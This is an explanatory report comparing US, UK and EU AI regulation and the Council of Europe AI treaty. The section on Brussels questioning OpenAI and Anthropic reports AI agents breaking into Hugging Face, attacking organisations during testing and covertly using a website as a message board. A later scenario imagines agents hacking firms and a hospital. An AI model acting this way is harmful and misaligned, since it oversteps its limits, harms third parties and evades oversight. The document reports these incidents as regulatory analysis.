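# How the United States, United Kingdom and European Union coordinate their rules on artificial intelligence

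## Who makes AI rules in Washington, London and Brussels, and how can they coordinate?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each make their own rules for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and for the businesses and public bodies that use them. They have no common AI law and no joint body that could pass one. Since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the three have tried to connect their rules through declarations, agreements between agencies, technical standards and a treaty. All three signed the treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on 5 September 2024. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, accepting its terms as binding.

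The reasons for coordinating are mostly practical, since companies sell the same models in all three places. The OECD, a policy organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, gives three reasons in its guide *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* Cooperation helps governments address problems that cross borders, reduces needless differences between the rules companies face, and keeps regulators from repeating one another's work. The guide also lists drawbacks: cooperation takes staff and time, can pull a country away from the rule it would have chosen alone, and can mean some loss of sovereignty, real or perceived.

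### Who can bind whom

The US Congress can pass a statute that binds companies in every state, but it has not passed a general law on AI. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Donald Trump remained opposed to regulation. Two months later, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

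The president can act without Congress by executive order, but an order mainly tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. It can put a duty on a private company only if an existing statute allows it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The main exception required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and for this Biden relied on a 1950 defence-production law. A later president can also cancel an order, as Trump did with Biden's on taking office in January 2025.

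The fifty states can make their own AI laws until Congress preempts them by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject. A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would allow preemption of state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. This division of authority makes it harder for foreign governments to coordinate with Washington, because US officials can promise what federal agencies will do, but not what Congress will pass or what California will require.

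Britain has the simplest system of the three. Parliament can make or repeal any law, and no court can strike down an Act. The government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers who want an AI law can usually get one. In March 2023 they chose not to seek one and published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. Each regulator can bind companies only within its own field and under powers Parliament has already given it.

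The EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to in the EU treaties, and national security remains their responsibility. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, must then agree on the text. A directive sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to reach it, usually within about two years. A regulation, according to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, is binding in full and applies directly in every member state as soon as it enters into force. EUR-Lex's *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's legal database, adds that those to whom a regulation applies must comply with it fully. The EU AI Act is a regulation, and it applies to a company based in London or San Francisco if that company sells an AI system in the EU.

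Parliament and Council can also authorise the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, and they can revoke that power. Changes to essential parts must go through the full legislative procedure again. That procedure is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. But no single leader can undo the result, whereas an American president can issue an executive order within a day and a successor can revoke it just as quickly.

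### The Council of Europe is not the EU

Three European bodies have similar names. The Council of the European Union is the EU's chamber of ministers, and the European Council is the regular meeting of the EU's national leaders. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU, founded in 1949 and with 46 member states. All 27 EU countries are members, according to the Council of Europe's *Map & Members* page. The United Kingdom is also a member, and remained one after leaving the EU.

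The Council of Europe, by its own account, brings governments together to agree minimum legal standards, then monitors how well each country applies the ones it has accepted. The best known of these standards is the European Convention on Human Rights. Unlike the EU, the Council cannot pass laws that apply directly inside a country.

The United States is not a member of the Council of Europe but is one of its five observer states, with Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See. Observers could speak and submit text in the committees that prepared the AI treaty, but only member states could vote, Hoxtell explains. The Council also opens its treaties to countries outside Europe, and the United States had already joined one of them, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 made it possible for the EU to join in its own name too. The Council is therefore one of the few places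 where the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU can all sign the same binding text on AI.

### Five instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments can coordinate without starting with a treaty. For the OECD, coordination includes any formal or informal arrangement through which countries cooperate to design, monitor or enforce rules. The OECD stresses that most countries use several at once. Five of these arrangements matter most for AI.

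A summit declaration, such as the one governments issued at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is a statement of shared intentions. It is not legally binding, so a government that ignores it cannot be taken to court for doing so. That government may be embarrassed, however, and others may trust its next promise less.

A memorandum of understanding usually links two agencies rather than two governments. It sets out what they will share, such as data, staff or methods, and is normally not legally binding. If one side stops cooperating, the other can too, and either can leave. The memorandum cannot give either agency powers that its legislature has withheld. Domestic secrecy laws still apply, so an official who leaks a partner's confidential material may face penalties at home even though the memorandum itself has none.

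A technical standard is a document, typically from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, that sets out how to build, test or manage a product. Compliance is voluntary, but under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, members are expected to use relevant international standards in their product rules, as the OECD's *Best Practice Principles on International Regulatory Co-operation* notes. A government that disregards them without good reason can face a trade complaint and, if it loses, retaliatory tariffs. This threat is fairly distant for AI, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and rules written for goods do not apply easily to software delivered online.

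Mutual recognition goes further, with one government accepting another's tests or certificates as meeting its own rules. The rules themselves usually stay different. A laboratory in one country can certify products against the other country's requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't have to test them twice. If one government stops honouring the arrangement, its partner can suspend recognition in return, and exporters on both sides go back to testing twice. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) includes a 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU as one of its cases. According to the OECD's summary, the study found that such agreements work only where rules already differ little and the regulators trust each other. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU do not comfortably meet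 either condition on AI.

Recognition can also be one-sided. In April 2020, during the pandemic mask shortage, the US Food and Drug Administration let health workers use respirators that met other countries' requirements. The agency didn't have to negotiate with those countries, and it could have reversed the decision just as easily.

A treaty is the only one of the five whose whole purpose is to create obligations under international law. Ratification, not signature, binds a state to its terms. A government that then breaks the treaty must end the breach and, in principle, make reparation to the other parties, which may suspend the treaty if the violation is serious. A court can hear the dispute only if the parties have accepted its jurisdiction. Human rights treaties are harder to enforce because the person harmed usually lives in the country that broke the rules, so other governments lose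 little and have little reason to retaliate. Enforcement relies instead on reports, reviews and public criticism. Within the EU, the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines, but no comparable mechanism exists between Washington, London and Brussels.

Each jurisdiction also has its own rules for approving and applying treaties. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only when Parliament legislates. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though presidents conclude many international agreements without that vote when existing law gives them the authority. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states.

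This ranking is by legal force, but a less binding instrument can have more practical effect. For example, a voluntary standard that every large developer follows may change more behaviour than a treaty with broad exemptions.

### Three things that "coordination" can mean

Officials who say they want to coordinate on AI may mean that everyone should have the same rules. This is called harmonisation, which the OECD defines as the adoption of joint rules by two or more jurisdictions. It removes differences between the rules themselves, but it is the most demanding option for governments, because each gives up some freedom to adapt the rules to its own conditions. Even then, national authorities may enforce the same text differently, as the EU's experience with directives shows.

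A more modest aim is interoperability, in which the rules differ but a company can satisfy them with one compliance effort. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that national laws need not be identical so long as their structure lets AI models, services and compliance work move from one jurisdiction to another. For example, a developer might write one safety report that regulators in all three places accept and each check against their own law. The OECD divides the costs that divergent rules impose on a trader into finding out what each country requires, adapting the product, and proving to each authority that it complies. A common report mainly cuts the cost of proving compliance, and it does not help a developer whose product one country permits and another bans.

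The least demanding form of coordination is sharing information without sharing rules. Governments exchange evidence, test results or warnings, and each decides alone what to do with them. In a long-running example from animal health, 182 countries use the World Organisation for Animal Health to report disease outbreaks, and the measures they have taken, in real time. Such sharing can build the trust that closer cooperation needs. But it can also go on for years without bringing countries' laws closer together, so a joint test of an AI model is poor evidence that the governments involved agree on regulation.

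### Regulatory competition

Governments may also use their rules to gain an advantage over one another, for instance by attracting companies, investment and skilled workers. This is called regulatory competition. The idea comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through their local policies. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) applies it to AI. The hopeful version is a "race to the top", in which governments experiment, companies and people move to the regime they prefer, and good rules win. In a "race to the bottom", governments cut protection to please industry and leave people exposed to harm.

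Smuha doubts that AI can meet the conditions the hopeful version needs. Governments can choose their own rules. But information about how well each regime works is hard to get without expensive lawyers, federal and supranational systems change course slowly, and moving staff and data centres between countries costs a lot. A country's rules also have effects beyond its border, since a system built only for export does its harm abroad. Smuha concedes that hard evidence on these points was lacking. Instead of moving, a company can more cheaply keep a product out of a market whose rules it dislikes. Technology firms were increasingly doing this in the EU and blaming its laws, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025).

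A government can also compete by exporting its rules. The EU's success at this is called the "Brussels effect", and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* distinguishes two forms of it. Other countries may copy an EU law, or companies may apply EU standards everywhere because that is simpler than running several versions of a product. Neither form requires an agreement between governments, so American and British companies could follow the same European rule worldwide even if their governments had not coordinated.

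According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), companies can exploit gaps between different governments' rules, but the market splits if governments defend their own rules too hard. The paper sets out four possible results: several local regimes side by side, international harmonisation, one power imposing its rules on the rest, or outright fragmentation. Harmonisation looks hardest for the largest players. The OECD finds that cooperation is easier between economies of different sizes, where it is obvious who makes the rules and who follows them, but the United States and the EU are both used to making them. For such pairs, the OECD suggests using an international text outside either side's law as a common anchor. A Council of Europe treaty could play roughly that role.

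### Autumn 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the three were at different stages. Biden signed the executive order on 30 October, without an AI statute from Congress to support it. Two days later Britain, which was not preparing an AI law, convened governments and companies at Bletchley Park. In Brussels, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act and did not reach a deal until December. Hoxtell reports that the treaty talks in Strasbourg had begun in earnest only that spring, because Commission officials had deliberately slowed them until the EU's member states gave the Commission a mandate. American negotiators had no comprehensive law at home from which to judge what they could accept.

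## How far apart are the three sets of rules at home?

By December 2026 the three sets of rules were further apart than when governments met at Bletchley Park. The EU had a binding AI law and had begun enforcing it. The United States had dropped its only federal reporting requirement for AI developers, while California and New York had passed their own laws. Britain still had no law written for AI. The rules differ most in their penalties and least in the paperwork that the EU and California require from developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

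### The AI Act's risk tiers and their new dates

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and, in most cases, inferring people's emotions at work or in school. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act allows high-risk systems but regulates them heavily. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police, and AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device. Providers must assess risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Most breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

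The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure. Users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial. These rules do not cover ordinary spam filters.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late, so Parliament and Council postponed the duties in the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. Systems already on the market by the relevant deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2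 August 2030.

The same law added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system built for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

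The law firm Cooley describes the Omnibus as targeted relief that leaves the Act's structure unchanged, which seems fair. Parliament and Council rejected one of the Commission's proposed cuts, so providers who decide that their own system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public EU database.

However, the delay matters to the people the rules are meant to protect. A jobseeker in the EU who is rejected by hiring software in 2026 cannot yet rely on the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, gives some protection, and Britain has kept its own version. For everyday uses like this, much of the difference between EU and UK rules will have no practical effect until December 2027.

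### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that releases a new model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give those businesses the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

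Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a quadrillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

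Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, smaller training runs can produce equally capable models, so the Commission can adjust the threshold.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code as evidence that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the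 Act and show in some other way that it complies.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She doubts that access is enough, because developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. In November, the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, for example about computing power, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

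Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises products whose maker built the underlying model, except in some fields such as policing and finance. When supervising these products, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and fine a company for each day it refuses to cooperate. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research elsewhere.

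### Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers involves two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both cases involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

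In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A month later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

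In October the AI Office sent the companies questions about the two break-ins. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, Uuk reports. It also asked about signs that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

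On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Euronews raised the question in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's preamble lends this some support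 because it calls for developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. But if the exemption protects the tests themselves, the AI Office would have no authority over a model until its developer released it.

Reporting has also been patchy. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report two other incidents. In one, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. In the other, its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company reads its reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI described the RubyGems activity as harmless and could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

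EU law applies to American firms, but so far it has only required them to answer questions. The Commission has not fined either company or restricted a model over these incidents.

### The United States without a federal AI law

President Trump cancelled President Biden's order in January 2025, so developers of the largest models no longer had to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests. The voluntary promises companies had made to Biden in 2023 remained in place, but no one could enforce them.

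Meanwhile, California and other states were passing their own laws, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against those he considered too burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them. The Commerce Department could also withhold some broadband funding from those states. The order also called for a bill that would let federal law override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

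An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed the statute Trump wanted. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Preemption on Trump's terms now looks less likely.

The US government can still restrict AI developers without an AI law. In June 2026 it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, as Fortune (2026) reported. Two months later the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, which the White House did not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Companies can read the AI Act before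 they release a model, but when a framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell what the government asked for or whether a company did it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 with Trump. They promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the Accord was "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) concluded in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, in practice, the terms left companies to police themselves.

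Under the Accord, the companies are now to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that misses a deadline does not break the law. Independent audits could be more demanding than much of what state law requires, depending on the standards and on whether the public sees the results.

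### California and New York

The binding American rules for frontier developers are in state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

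New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended text largely follows California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

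The two statutes correspond to only one part of the AI Act, its duties on systemic-risk models. They have no risk tiers for hiring or credit software and do not require approval before sale.

### Britain's existing regulators

Britain's existing regulators apply its general laws to AI. If a bank's lending model treats women unfairly, equality law applies and the Financial Conduct Authority may act. If a chatbot leaks personal data, the Information Commissioner can investigate. The advantages are that regulators know their own sectors, most of the law is already in force, and companies do not have to work out whether their products count as "high-risk" AI. However, no regulator has general responsibility for supervising frontier developers, who deal with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) voluntarily.

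Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses, spent more than a year examining the UK's approach to regulating AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concluded that the approach was not enough. The committee found that many laws may apply to an AI system, but together they are "patchy and confused", and no single body coordinates the regulators. People often do not know that AI has affected them, so they have little chance of complaining. The committee received evidence that employers had used AI to flag workers for discipline without good reason, and that prisoners had been profiled in ways that affected ethnic minorities most.

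The committee also objected to large developers passing liability for a model to the business or public body that uses it, often the weaker party and the one less able to find a fault. The AI Act partly addresses this by placing duties directly on the provider, but British law has no general equivalent.

UK ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but have not introduced a bill. The committee wants a bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scheme much like the EU's, with risk tiers, bans on some uses, and checks by everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system. The scheme would go further than the AI Act in two respects. It would require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, whereas the Act lets most providers assess their own systems. It would also prohibit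 very powerful AI that risks widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control.

The government can reject these recommendations. They also come from a human rights committee, so they give less weight to the economic case for lighter rules. Still, they identify gaps in the law that a good regulator could not fill alone.

### One release, one incident

Suppose an American company with annual sales of $20 billion trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and releases the model in the US, UK and EU in January 2027. In March, agents running on the model break into several firms' servers and copy customer records. No one is hurt. The table sets out the rules written for AI. For Britain, it also includes data protection law, which is the main law that would apply there.

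| Place | What the company must publish at release | Whom it must tell about the incident | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Summary of training material; under the Code, summaries of its safety framework and model report where these help to reduce risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; under the Code, within 5 days for a serious cyberattack | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here $600 million) |
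| California | Safety framework and a report on the model | Office of Emergency Services, if the incident meets the legal definition | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Much the same as in California | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, under a similar definition | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
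| US federal government | Nothing under an AI statute | No one under an AI statute | No deadline | None under the White House Accord |
| UK | Nothing specific to AI | The Information Commissioner, if the company is responsible for the data | 72 hours where feasible | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to report |

The hacked firms would have duties of their own. In Britain and the EU they would normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and American states have their own data breach laws.

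The company might have to report to the EU within five days and never to California. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers loss of control or theft of a model if someone dies or is injured, and harm from a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Theft of customer records would probably not qualify. The company could also argue that the theft was not "serious" enough to report under the AI Act, as OpenAI's reporting record suggests.

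Now suppose the agents attack a hospital and a patient dies. California and New York would both require a report, New York within 72 hours. The Code allows ten days for a death, but only two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If more patients were in imminent danger, California would have the shortest deadline, at 24 hours. Britain would still have no AI-specific duty to report, although the police, health regulators and coroner could become involved.

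The penalties differ much more than the deadlines. In this example, the EU's maximum fine is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Actual fines could be lower, and they are hard to predict because neither the EU nor California has much of a record of fines under these rules.

### Do companies make the rules converge?

A common view is that these differences matter less because global companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. This is most plausible for work that a developer does once for each model. Training a frontier model twice to meet two sets of rules would be very expensive, and a safety test done for the EU also provides evidence about the model that Californians use. Companies can much more easily vary labels, age checks and consent screens by country.

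The Code's safety chapter and SB 53 are a good place to test the claim, since both apply to the same few developers.

| Clause | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Presumed to apply above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Weapons of the same kinds, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and loss of control, if they could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage |
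| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; the public may see only a summary | Goes on the company's website, with limited redactions |
| Decision to release | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set beforehand | No general test of acceptable risk; the developer must follow its own framework |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | The developer must disclose how far it used them |
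| Use inside the company | Part of the risk assessment over the model's life | Summary of risks to the state, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Staff who raise concerns | A promise not to retaliate | Legal protection, and an anonymous channel at large developers |

A developer could write much of its framework once for both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code, since both call for an explanation of how the company finds dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and who is responsible. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that had signed the Code as meeting California's requirements. California did not adopt this form of interoperability, though SB 53 does let the state accept incident reports made under a suitable federal standard.

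Neither the Code nor SB 53 is stricter on every point. The Code is more demanding before release, because it calls for outside evaluation and a decision that the risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires developers to publish more and gives their staff firmer protection. A company that followed only the Code would still break Californian law if it kept its framework confidential, so it has to combine the two. Anthropic published a compliance framework specifically for SB 53 in December 2025.

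Other governments do not gain the EU's powers when a company follows the Code worldwide. The company sends its report on a model to the AI Office, and neither California nor Britain can fine it for breaking a commitment it made to the EU. Meta's refusal to sign and OpenAI's selective reporting suggest that companies do not automatically choose the most demanding option, even inside the EU. Of these laws, New York's and California's are the most alike, and legislators made them so by amending a bill.

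Some companies have kept products out of the EU instead. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones on 31 March 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was "unpredictable". Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over the use of personal data for training. OpenAI left out the EU and the UK when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, and added both about two months later.

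These cases show that firms withhold products from Europe, but they are weak evidence against the AI Act. All three decisions came before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and two of the products arrived within a year. Britain had no AI law when it missed the launch of Sora, so such a law cannot explain that delay. Privacy and competition law seem to have mattered more, and the EU would still differ from the United States in those fields if it repealed the AI Act.

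## What does the treaty require, and who shaped it?

The Framework Convention puts duties on governments, which then decide what to ask of companies, whereas the AI Act and California's SB 53 put duties on companies directly. A business cannot break the treaty or be fined under it.

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius has 36 articles, most of them short and general. Many require each party, meaning a state or the EU once it has ratified, to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal. The word "maintain" means that a country whose laws already reach the goal can keep them and pass nothing new. The measures need not even be laws, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, because official guidance, administrative practice or court rulings can be enough. The report is not binding, but courts and governments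 can use it to interpret the treaty.

### Principles and remedies

Under the treaty, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The negotiators took this definition from the OECD. It excludes simpler software that only follows rules people have written. The treaty would therefore cover a model that has learned from old cases to spot likely fraud, but not a fixed formula that ends a benefit above a certain income. The duties apply from a system's design to its retirement, but only to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

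Each party must make sure that AI is consistent with its existing human rights obligations. The negotiators did not intend to create new rights, so the article's requirements would differ between countries. For example, Britain and all the EU's member states belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, but the United States does not. Parties must also try to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, and to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions or the independence of judges.

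The treaty then sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some are more binding than others. Parties must take measures "to ensure" accountability for harm, but they need only take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability. On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on them to allow supervised environments for testing new systems. Transparency includes identifying AI-generated content, and the explanatory report suggests using labels and watermarks where these work.

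The articles on remedies matter most to people harmed by an AI system. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that the system and its use are documented. Authorised bodies must receive this information, as must the people affected where appropriate. Those people must get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to the authorities. The party must also provide procedural safeguards, which could include human review.

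The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is weaker, since a party must only "seek to ensure" that they are told. A chatbot on a government website would normally need such a notice, but police would not have to give one if it would defeat the purpose of an operation.

Each party decides for itself what "significantly" and "substantially" mean. A ministry might argue, for instance, that a risk score did not substantially inform a decision because an official also read the file. The treaty's remedies depend on these thresholds, which may prove as easy to avoid as the AI Act's high-risk label. The Act lets some systems in sensitive fields such as asylum escape that label if, say, they perform only a "narrow procedural task". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) finds these exceptions ambiguous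 and doubts that the treaty's lack of risk tiers makes it weaker than the Act. The treaty's general duties have no such exceptions, but the thresholds for its remedies weaken her argument.

### Risk assessment and HUDERIA

Article 16 requires parties to have measures for finding, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for a system's purpose and the severity and likelihood of harm. They must apply throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes. A government can meet these requirements with a law that sorts systems by risk, as the EU has done, or by having organisations assess their own systems.

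The treaty requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself bans no uses, and a party can decide against a ban after making the assessment.

The Council of Europe and Britain's Alan Turing Institute developed an assessment method called HUDERIA to help governments apply Article 16. It involves examining how a system affects people's rights and democratic institutions, recording the risks and reducing them. The method came out in November 2024, and countries can use it without signing the treaty. Hoxtell reports that a training course in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries, including some from small and medium-sized companies.

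HUDERIA is voluntary and can be adapted to local circumstances, so two governments could apply it to the same system and reach different conclusions. Hoxtell also found that funding for further training was uncertain. A shared method could still save work if regulators accepted one another's assessments, but the treaty does not require them to.

### No court, no fines and no frontier rules

The parties would handle most enforcement themselves. Each must name one or more bodies to oversee compliance and give them enough independence, expertise and power to do it. These could be data protection authorities, equality bodies or a unit inside a government department, provided that unit is independent enough of the officials it supervises.

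The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, where they can discuss problems, exchange information and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public bodies and companies. The Conference must agree its own procedures by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so Hoxtell expects the first countries to ratify to have the most say over how detailed and how public these reports are.

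If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty has no court of its own and no fines, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice. Individuals cannot sue a government under it at the European Court of Human Rights.

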